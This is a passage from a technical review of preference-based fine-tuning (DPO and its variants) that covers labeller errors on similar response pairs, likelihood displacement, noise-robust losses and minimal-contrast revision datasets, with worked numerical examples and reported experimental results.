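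They illustrate the idea with phone plans. One charges $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte, another $10.95 and $4.45, and a third $32 and $1.60. For a customer who uses 5 gigabytes a month, the total costs are $28.25, $33.20 and $40. The first plan is $4.95 cheaper than the second overall. Their monthly fees differ by $0.05 and their data charges by $5.00, which add up to $5.05, so the ratio is 4.95 to 5.05, or 0.98. The second plan is $6.80 cheaper than the third overall. It is $21.05 cheaper on the monthly fee and $14.25 more expensive on data, which add up to $35.30, so the ratio is only 0.19. The theory predicts that people will make many more mistakes in the second comparison, even though the difference in total cost is larger.

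Concentrating the differences in fewer features also helps people choose correctly. In one of their examples, every feature has a weight of 1, and the options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The differences are 7, −8 and 4, so the gap is 3, the distance is 19 and the ratio of gap to distance is 0.16. Changing the first option to (3, 14, 9) leaves the gap at 3 but reduces the distance to 5, which raises the ratio to 0.6. With a squared ratio, the chance of a correct choice increases from 56% to 73%.

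The theory implies that similarity between written responses need not cause labelling errors. The two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in the date have a ratio of 1, because one is better on the date and equal on everything else. Choosing between an accurate timeline and a more vivid story with a few mistakes involves a trade-off, so people should find that pair harder to compare. Minority tastes and different criteria are also more likely to cause disagreement about such pairs. A labeller who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about style can disagree about the timeline and the story, but they are unlikely to disagree about the two accounts that differ only in the date.

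The estimated value of a label also depends on which theory is used. Halving every difference between two responses halves both the gap and the distance, so under this theory the label stays equally reliable, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model it becomes noisier and less informative.

### Does the evidence support the theory?

Shubatt and Yang tested their model on large sets of choices between two options. The choices were between lotteries, between payments at different times, or between goods with several features, whose worth the experimenters had fixed in advance. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the most severe trade-offs than on those with the mildest. They also took longer over difficult trade-offs, felt less sure and made more errors, as measured against a benchmark. According to Shubatt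 and Yang, near-indifference and differences between people cannot fully explain these relationships. Their model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods and over 90% in the other two kinds of choice.

These experiments are better tests of similarity than the robot studies, because they examine distance and the value gap together. But a phone plan has only two numbers, which a person can read at a glance, and nobody in these experiments had to find a difference in a long text.

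Si (2026) raises a different objection in *Is Complexity the Problem?* Researchers often combine choices from many people and analyse them as if one person had made them all, which can make differences in taste look like difficulty. In one experiment, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If the chance of each choice depended only on the gap in value between the two snacks, KitKat would have to beat fruit snacks more than 84% of the time, because those two are the furthest apart. One might conclude from these figures that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare.

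But the same figures can come from people who never hesitate and always follow their own ranking. Suppose 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% rank fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% rank fruit snacks first and KitKat last. The three percentages are then exactly 84, 58 and 61.

Si developed a statistical test that allows for differences in taste and applied it to two experiments, one on snacks and one in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences in taste explained the choices better than difficulty did. But difficulty is needed to explain some patterns. If everyone has a fixed ranking, and 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, then at least 80% must prefer A to C. Si shows that differences in taste cannot explain a share of only 60% for A over C, even if individual choices are partly random, as long as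 each person's choices depend only on how much more they value one option than the other.

The objection applies most strongly to models fitted to choices from different people. It applies less to Shubatt and Yang's finding about repeated problems, since a person with stable tastes would answer the same way twice. It also does not support the premise that close pairs are harder to judge. If anything, it suggests that many disagreements about distant pairs are sincere differences in taste.

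Collecting repeat labels from the same person would help in preference data too. Suppose 60% of labels favour one response. If every labeller picks it with a probability of 60%, two labels from the same person will agree 52% of the time. If 60% of labellers always pick it and 40% never do, two labels from the same person will always agree. Two labels from different people agree 52% of the time in both cases, so agreement between people, the usual measure, does not distinguish individual error from a minority taste.

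### A worse near-copy can act as a decoy

A close pair can also distort the labels on other pairs if labellers see several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that choices between two options are noisy but still favour the better one on average, while choices among three are systematically biased.

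Suppose a labeller has to compare two responses about removing red wine from a jumper. One recommends cold water and wool detergent, the other recommends salt and soda water, and the labeller can't tell which is better. A third response is the same as the first but leaves out the detergent. The labeller can easily see that it is worse than the first, but can't compare it with the salt method.

Beating the copy is evidence that the full version is good. Suppose the labeller starts out thinking every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected quality of the salt method stays at 0.5, while that of the full version rises to two thirds, the average of the better of two random values. The labeller will therefore choose the full version, even if the salt method is better. Shubatt and Yang prove that this happens more than half the time whenever the two main options are hard enough to compare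 and the inferior one is easier to compare with one of them than with the other. Experiments on consumer choice have documented such decoy effects since the early 1980s.

Sampled responses often include near-copies, so rankings may favour a model's standard answer over a better but unusual one simply because there are more variants of the standard answer. This is a prediction, since the experiments were on consumer products, not model responses.

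### Differences that readers miss

The ratio theory cannot hold for arbitrarily small differences. When two options differ in a single feature that everyone values, one dominates the other, so the ratio is 1 and the choice should be as easy as possible. But in an example by Bıyık and colleagues, people could not see the difference between robot movements at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The S-EPOA results suggest the same limit. Speed is almost the only feature that matters for a robot that should run as fast as possible, yet labellers made more errors as the difference in return shrank. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some cases of dominance are easier to recognise than others, but leave this out of their model.

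Small differences are easier to overlook in long texts. A participant in DAPPER needed about 7 seconds for each comparison, whereas reading two 300-word accounts takes two to three minutes. If one account contains a wrong date, a labeller who skims may not reach that sentence, or may assume that it is the same in both.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $n$ be the probability that a labeller notices the decisive difference and $a$ the probability of a correct label after noticing it. If labellers who miss it guess, the share of correct labels is

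$$na + \frac{1-n}{2}$$

Suppose 98% of labellers who notice the wrong date choose the right account, and those who miss it guess at random. If 90% notice it, 93% of labels will be correct. If only half notice it, 74% will be correct, which under the Bradley-Terry model would suggest a quality gap of about 1, compared with nearly 4 if everyone noticed.

Similarity may therefore make human labelling easier by removing trade-offs, but it can also make it harder by hiding the one difference that matters. In two short answers, a labeller will probably notice a changed date or a missing "not", so a similar pair with a large quality gap should be easy to label. In two long answers, labellers could often miss the same change. None of the studies of text or robots discussed here varied similarity, quality gap and length independently, so it is unclear at what length similarity begins to cause more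 errors than it prevents.

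## What training does with close pairs and wrong labels

If labellers overlook the wrong date in one of two long accounts, the damage depends on how training uses their labels. DPO adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step for one labelled pair is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

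Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log probability of response $y$ fastest. The weight scales the step, and the difference in brackets gives its direction.

### Shared tokens cancel

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. In the two accounts that date the Moon landing to 1969 and 1959, every token before the date has the same context, so its gradient is the same in both responses and the subtraction removes it. The tokens after the date have slightly different contexts, so their gradients cancel only partly. If both accounts go on to say "eight years after Kennedy's 1961 speech", training will make that phrase more probable after 1969 than after 1959. Apart from such effects, the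 training step mostly changes the probabilities of the two dates.

Much less cancels in a distant pair. If labellers prefer an accurate timeline to an essay claiming that the landing was staged, the training step reinforces accuracy, but also the timeline's bullet points, length and tone. Separating these effects requires other pairs in which accurate responses have a different style.

A close pair gives a more precise training signal than a dissimilar pair, unless its two responses differ only trivially, as "came home safely" and "returned safely" do.

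### Why some wrong labels count for more

The weight equals $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. All implicit rewards are zero when training starts, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If training then produces an implicit reward gap of 3 in favour of the better response, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.95, so one wrong label has about as much weight as 20 correct ones. At a gap of 0.2, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, so a wrong label has only slightly more weight than a correct one.

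Wrong labels are therefore most disruptive where the model already ranks the responses correctly and with confidence. Overlooking a date in a close pair can do a lot of harm, because the pair gets a high weight and the training step mostly concerns the date. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without the weight, so removing it is not a solution.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also identify pairs that the model ranks strongly against their label as the most likely to disrupt training. They analysed SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log probability by the length of the response. A larger $\beta$ increases the gradient on these pairs and reduces it on pairs the model already ranks well.

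They cite earlier results for DPO in which the best $\beta$ depended on the reward gap. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% after training on low-gap pairs, but rose from 7% to 31% after training on high-gap pairs. SimPO has a target margin, which sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. In their own test, reducing this margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on low-gap pairs, but left it at 30–31% on high-gap pairs. Requiring a large difference in score between two responses of similar quality seems harmful even if the labels are correct.

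### How much information random errors destroy

The usual model of labelling error adds a second stage to the Bradley-Terry model. A labeller first forms a preference, and then something reverses the label with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. If the better response would win with probability $p$ without errors, the share of labels in its favour becomes

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

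Labelling errors shrink the reward gap that DPO learns between two responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the recorded label favours the better response. If the true preference probability $p$ is 90% and no labels are flipped, the gap should be 2.2. A flip rate of 20% reduces $q$ to 74% and the gap to 1.05, so the model still ranks the better response first, but by about half the margin.

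This balance requires many labels on comparable pairs. With a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a large model trained for long enough can fit individual wrong labels.

Errors also reduce how much each label can teach. With flips, the Fisher information in one label becomes

$$\mathcal I(\mathbf z)=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}\;\mathbf z\mathbf z^{\top}$$

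At a tie, $p$ and $q$ are both 1/2, and label errors multiply the information by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. This factor is 0.64 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20% and 0.16 at 30%, so a developer would need 1.6, 2.8 or 6.3 times as many labels to get the same information. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same scaling, $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, for the number of labelled pairs that its error-correcting version of DPO needs.

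The loss is greater for pairs with a clear winner. The following table returns to the example with a single feature of weight 1, where the quality gap equals the feature difference:

| Feature difference | No flips | 5% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.024 |

At a difference of 2.4, most of the label's information about the size of the weight comes from the rare cases where the worse response wins. Random errors make these cases hard to detect, so a 30% flip rate leaves only about 5% of the information, compared with 15% at a difference of 0.5.

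The flip rates in the table are assumptions, and the case for distant pairs depends heavily on the true rates. If labellers mislabel the closer pair 30% of the time and the more distant pair 5% of the time, a label on the more distant pair is worth about 28 on the closer pair, compared with 7 if there are no errors. If the rates are reversed, as Shubatt and Yang's theory allows when distant responses involve difficult trade-offs, a label on the closer pair is worth about two on the more distant pair.

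### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Training can also go wrong when every label is correct. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probability of chosen responses fell on test data too.

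Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The first experiments used a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. Training OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When the two answers were "Yes" and "No", the chosen answer again lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself such as "yes".

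An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden state by a vector for that token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" differ in only one component, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", the gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of the first vector minus the second, which is +1 in that component. A step of one unit has the following effect:

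| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% |

"No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the subtraction has cancelled what the two negative answers have in common, and the direction that remains points towards "Yes". (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which this example leaves out.)

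Other pairs in the dataset can add to the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. In larger datasets, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in other pairs. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of displacement.

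### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs cause displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\mathbf s_c^{\top}\mathbf s_r-\lVert\mathbf s_c\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf s_c$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, with the prompt included, and $\mathbf s_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means greater similarity and, according to the paper's analysis, more displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden state freely.

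CHES differs considerably from the embedding similarity in REAL. If both sums have a norm of 10 and their cosine is 0.9, the score is $90-100=-10$. Doubling the rejected sum's norm leaves the cosine unchanged but raises the score to $180-100=80$. Two identical responses score 0, which is not the maximum. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, so Razin and colleagues corrected for length when they used the score to filter data.

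The score also depends on which response is chosen. A developer can use it to filter labelled pairs, but before labelling would have to calculate it twice for each pair, once with each response as the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues tested CHES by training three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest-scoring pairs to the highest. Groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. The chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the highest group and gained some in the lowest. Edit distance, which earlier work had blamed for displacement, did not predict it, and neither did the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. The results therefore don't show that pairs with similar wording, or with a high cosine in REAL's sense, are harmful to train on.

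### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing refusals, and sampled two responses to each from versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused most such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them.

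After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Wrong labels do not explain these drops well, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results, and training a model to favour one refusal over another should not by itself make it comply.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

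The filter mainly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, while pairs with one of each tended to have low scores. It therefore selected for a clear difference in quality as well as distance between hidden states, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A developer could have done much the same here by keeping only pairs with exactly one refusal.

### Filtering in general-purpose training

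In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that filtering by CHES did not help when they trained Llama 3 8B on the general instructions in UltraFeedback. They measured performance by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's responses with those of a reference model.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
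|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.73% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% |
| DPO on the 90% selected by CHES | 8.13% |
| DPO on the 50% selected by CHES | 6.16% |
| MixDPO, split by rating gap | 14.42% |
| MixDPO, split by embedding distance | 8.75% |

Some of the loss from filtering may come from having fewer pairs. The results also fit a remark by Razin and colleagues that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following. Displacement is harmful when probability shifts from a refusal to compliance, but not when it shifts from an answer to an equally good paraphrase. Calculating the scores also took 50 minutes on eight high-end processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the whole dataset.

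MixDPO, Pang and colleagues' own method, trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. It then uses the remaining 7,387 near-ties only for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the chosen response without training it against the rejected one. Imitation makes sense when both responses are good, because the choice between them hardly matters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that an ambiguous pair may contain useful information even if a loss like DPO's is the wrong way to extract it.

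However, MixDPO lost its advantage when Pang and colleagues simulated noisy ratings by swapping a tenth of the pairs with the hardest tenth. Its win rate fell to 8.72%, below that of ordinary DPO. Their evidence that DPO does poorly on near-ties is more consistent. With 5,000 pairs in each group, performance declined as the rating gap shrank, and training with DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings left Llama slightly below its starting point, at 2.7–2.9%.

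The quality gap also predicted which pairs needed different treatment better than embedding distance did. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with a larger rating gap tended to be closer in embedding, whereas the reverse would be expected if close pairs were usually near-ties. They suspect a weakness in the embedding model. Another possible reason is that UltraFeedback combines responses from different models, which may differ a lot in style while being equally good. It would be unsafe to assume, without checking, that close pairs in such a dataset have a small quality gap.

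### Losses that allow for errors

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. Write $\mathcal L(a,b)$ for the DPO loss when $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ the rejected one. Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed by Mitchell in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, while robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the expected effect of the errors:

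$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_c,y_r)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_r,y_c)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose again that 90% of people prefer the better response and that a 20% flip rate reduces its share of the labels to 74%. With enough data, DPO learns 74%. cDPO learns only 64%, because the errors have already moved the share toward 50% and its smoothing moves it further. rDPO recovers the true 90%.

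cDPO does keep the model from becoming too sure of any single label. At a flip rate of 20%, its loss on one pair is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 1.4, whereas the DPO loss falls indefinitely. rDPO gives up this protection, because its weight on a pair never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, however confident the model is.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They removed all pairs with a reward gap of 0.1 or less, then flipped 40% of the remaining labels. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which was as good as DPO on clean labels. The test shows that rDPO can correct random flips on pairs with a clear winner, but it did not cover near-ties.

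Robust losses can also make results worse when few labels are wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a model to write reward functions for allocating health workers. With clean labels, DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, while two robust alternatives had win rates of 40.0% and 35.3%. One of these alternatives, DPO-PRO, overtook DPO as the noise increased.

### One error rate for all pairs

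cDPO and rDPO use the same flip rate for the whole dataset, which is a poor assumption if errors concentrate in near-ties. Suppose that half of the pairs have a clear winner and a flip rate of 5%, while the other half are near-ties with a flip rate of 35%. The average is 20%, so that is the rate the developer gives rDPO:

| | Clear winner | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the better response | 90% | 60% |
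| Flip rate | 5% | 35% |
| Labels for the better response | 86% | 53% |
| Share that rDPO infers at a flip rate of 20% | 110% | 55% |

A share of 110% is impossible, so the loss has no minimum on the clear pairs, and training widens the gap for as long as it runs. The correction is too weak on the near-ties.

Developers can easily overestimate the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise levels of 20–40% in preference data, but that range includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for divided labels on near-ties, so a developer who treats those labels as flips corrects for them twice.

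Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts it from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities and the gap in implicit reward. It puts this rate into the formula for $q$ and minimises $-\log q$, with $p$ now standing for the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The following weights show how the losses differ at a flip rate of 20%:

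| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

FA-DPO gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction, so one missed date no longer outweighs many correct labels. But it may also ignore correct labels when the model's prediction is wrong. The model therefore needs to be reasonably accurate before the method relies on it. Xu and colleagues found that an initial phase devoted to the flip estimates helped greatly.

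After Xu and colleagues artificially flipped 40% of the preference labels in UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 65% with DPO and 64% with rDPO. But these flips were unusually easy to predict, because their estimated probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two responses, and FA-DPO used length to predict them. Xu and colleagues had also removed pairs with a score gap of 0.5 or less before flipping the labels. When they trained the smaller Pythia 1B on the full dataset without artificial flips, FA-DPO improved ranking accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the win rate of the generated responses stayed at 67%.

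Correcting labels before training has a similar problem with close pairs. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a helper model on about 50 trusted pairs, then swaps the labels on any pair where this model assigns the chosen response a much lower probability per token than the rejected one. A wrong date in a long account may barely change this per-token average, just as it may barely change an averaged embedding. *PORT* (2026) points out a related problem with filtering, which can discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are at fault.

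A developer cannot tell from the labels alone which pairs need correcting. If 60% of labels favour one response, the pair may be a near-tie with no labelling errors, or 90% of people may prefer that response and 37.5% of the labels may be flipped. Both cases produce the same 60% split, however many labels the developer collects. DPO therefore learns the same small gap in both, which is right for a near-tie but far too small for two accounts with different dates. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a fact check or a careful second reading with the differences highlighted.

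## Close pairs made on purpose: similar wording with a clear difference in quality

Developers can know which of two close responses is better by creating the difference themselves. For example, a developer who takes an account of the Moon landing with the wrong date and corrects only the date doesn't need a labeller to compare the two versions. The result is a minimal-contrast pair, a close pair that differs only in what makes one response better. The argument for training on such pairs is that a model cannot learn an irrelevant difference from a pair that doesn't contain one, which is unrelated to locating a boundary.

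### Why irrelevant differences matter

Suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy and length, and both weights start at 0. If the chosen response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, the first training step raises both weights by the same amount. If the more accurate response is shorter in half of the pairs, the changes to the length weight cancel on average but add noise. If it is longer in every pair, no amount of data can separate the two features. Pairs that differ in accuracy but not in length avoid both problems.

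A minimal contrast removes the irrelevant differences between two responses and leaves the relevant one at full size, so the responses are similar in wording but not nearly tied in quality. This is consistent with the earlier result that halving every difference gains nothing, because that also halves the relevant difference.

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument with artificial data. In the first task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in capitals or lowercase. The rejected response was always in lowercase, and the correct one was in lowercase in one dataset and in capitals in the other. In the second task, the model had to write a story that began and ended with given sentences. The rejected response left out one of those sentences, and the chosen response told either the same story as the rejected one or a different story.

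Pairs without the irrelevant difference produced larger improvements in both tasks. When the correct answers were in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but did less well at the task. When the stories differed, accuracy fell below its starting point. The stories presumably did not differ in any consistent way, so this suggests that random irrelevant differences can also do harm.

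Huang and Goyal saw something similar with ordinary prompts. They trained Llama 2 7B on pairs in which Gemma 2 9B wrote every chosen response and Mistral 7B every rejected one. The trained model used more emojis, bold text and bullet points, much as Gemma did. (They count five of the ten tokens that increased most as emojis, but at least one of these is the code for a line break.) Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although the length-controlled rate rose slightly. In another run, they used human solutions to school mathematics problems as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations.

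### CLAIR: revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, introduced a general way to make minimal-contrast pairs, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). It works as follows:

1. The model in training, here Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers a prompt. This answer becomes the rejected response.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, receives the prompt and the answer. Its instructions are to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. It reasons about the changes before making them.
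3. The revision becomes the chosen response, without any further comparison.
4. A filter removes revisions that have the wrong format or change the length too much.

This left 29,000 pairs from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one pair, the user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. GPT-4-turbo corrects the mistake, which alone would be a minimal contrast, but it also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

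D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same prompts. Word overlap here is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both responses.

| Dataset | How the pairs were made | Word overlap | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer, and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Two answers by Llama, compared by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 1,258 |
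| Off-policy judge | Two answers by other models, with UltraFeedback's labels | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | Llama's answer, and a new answer by GPT-4-turbo as the chosen one | 24% | 1,607 |

The CLAIR paper says its method gives the best contrasts "by a wide margin", but its pairs are only slightly closer than two ordinary samples from the same model. Their edit distance is 1,108 characters, about the length of a 180-word paragraph and far more than correcting a date would require.

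They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with several other losses, including one of their own, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero has a separate term for each response, which pushes the chosen one's implicit reward up and the rejected one's down. The main test was MixEval-Hard, 988 difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama began at 41.45%. Training lasted 18 passes through the data, and the researchers tested the model after each:

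| Dataset | DPO, best pass | DPO, average | APO-zero, best pass | APO-zero, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

The comparison between the first and last rows is the best evidence here for the argument from irrelevant differences. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both datasets, but revising Llama's answer worked much better than writing a new one. Low overlap alone cannot explain the harm from the new answers, because the off-policy pairs overlapped even less and did much less harm. Those pairs were probably less harmful because various models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the two did not always differ in style in the same way.

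The evidence that revision is better than comparing two of the model's own answers is weaker. With DPO, the revised pairs did worse on this set of questions and about equally well on a second set, where the best gains were 5.05 and 5.20 points. With APO-zero, they did better on both sets. But a single score on 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and reporting the best of 18 passes makes every gain look larger. On AlpacaEval 2, pairs of the model's own answers gained up to 7.6 points, depending on the loss, and the revised pairs gained at most 5.1.

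### Correcting an answer with a better one at hand

DPO benefited from edited pairs in an experiment by Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They took existing UltraFeedback pairs and asked GPT-4 to correct the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide. The corrected version then replaced the chosen response.

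| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original pairs | 16.0% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, edited pairs | 20.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B, original pairs | 15.1% | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B, edited pairs | 18.6% | 13.8% | 15.9% |

Arena-Hard also uses a judge model to compare responses with a reference model's. Llama won about as often as after training on the original pairs, and its only improvement was that its answers were about a quarter shorter. Mistral improved on all three measures. In separate experiments with Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on mathematics.

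Training on CLAIR pairs had the opposite effect on length. With DPO, it made Llama's answers 966 characters longer, compared with 341 characters after training on its own judged answers. GPT-4-turbo had been instructed to make answers more engaging, and additions like the remark about culinary capitals make them longer. A reviser that writes every chosen response can introduce a consistent difference in style, which more data cannot correct.

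Jiang and colleagues also compared pairs that were already close with pairs made close by editing. They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, apparently measured relative to length, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each. Before editing, the length-controlled win rate was 7.7% for the closest group, 10.5% for the third and 7.9% for the most distant. Editing reduced the third group's average distance to 0.56, almost the same as the closest group's 0.57, and its win rate rose to 12.5%. Equally close pairs can therefore differ a lot in value, probably because the edited ones differ more clearly in quality. However, the two groups had different prompts, and GPT-4 may simply have written better chosen responses.

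Shared wording did not help without a useful contrast. When the rejected response was the model's own continuation of the chosen response's opening, Llama's win rate was 15.2%, slightly below the 16.0% for ordinary pairs. Making a good response worse was also less effective than correcting a bad one, with win rates of 18.9% and 22.4% respectively under a modified DPO loss that gives extra weight to the changed tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes because they have been trained to write well. If so, correcting an error that the model actually made is more useful than adding one to a good response, such as changing the date of the Moon landing to 1959.

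### Errors move from the labeller to the reviser

Nobody compares the two responses in a CLAIR pair, so no labeller can miss the decisive difference or mark the wrong response by accident. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well people label close pairs, but they do show that similar wording is not harmful in itself.

The label is still an assumption, because a revision can fail. In SPaR, the model that corrected failed answers judged 90.5% of its own corrections successful after three rounds of training, while GPT-4o accepted only 79%. A correction that GPT-4o rejected may still have improved the answer, so the 21% it rejected are not necessarily all labelling errors. But the more errors a reviser misses, the more near-ties will be labelled as clear preferences.

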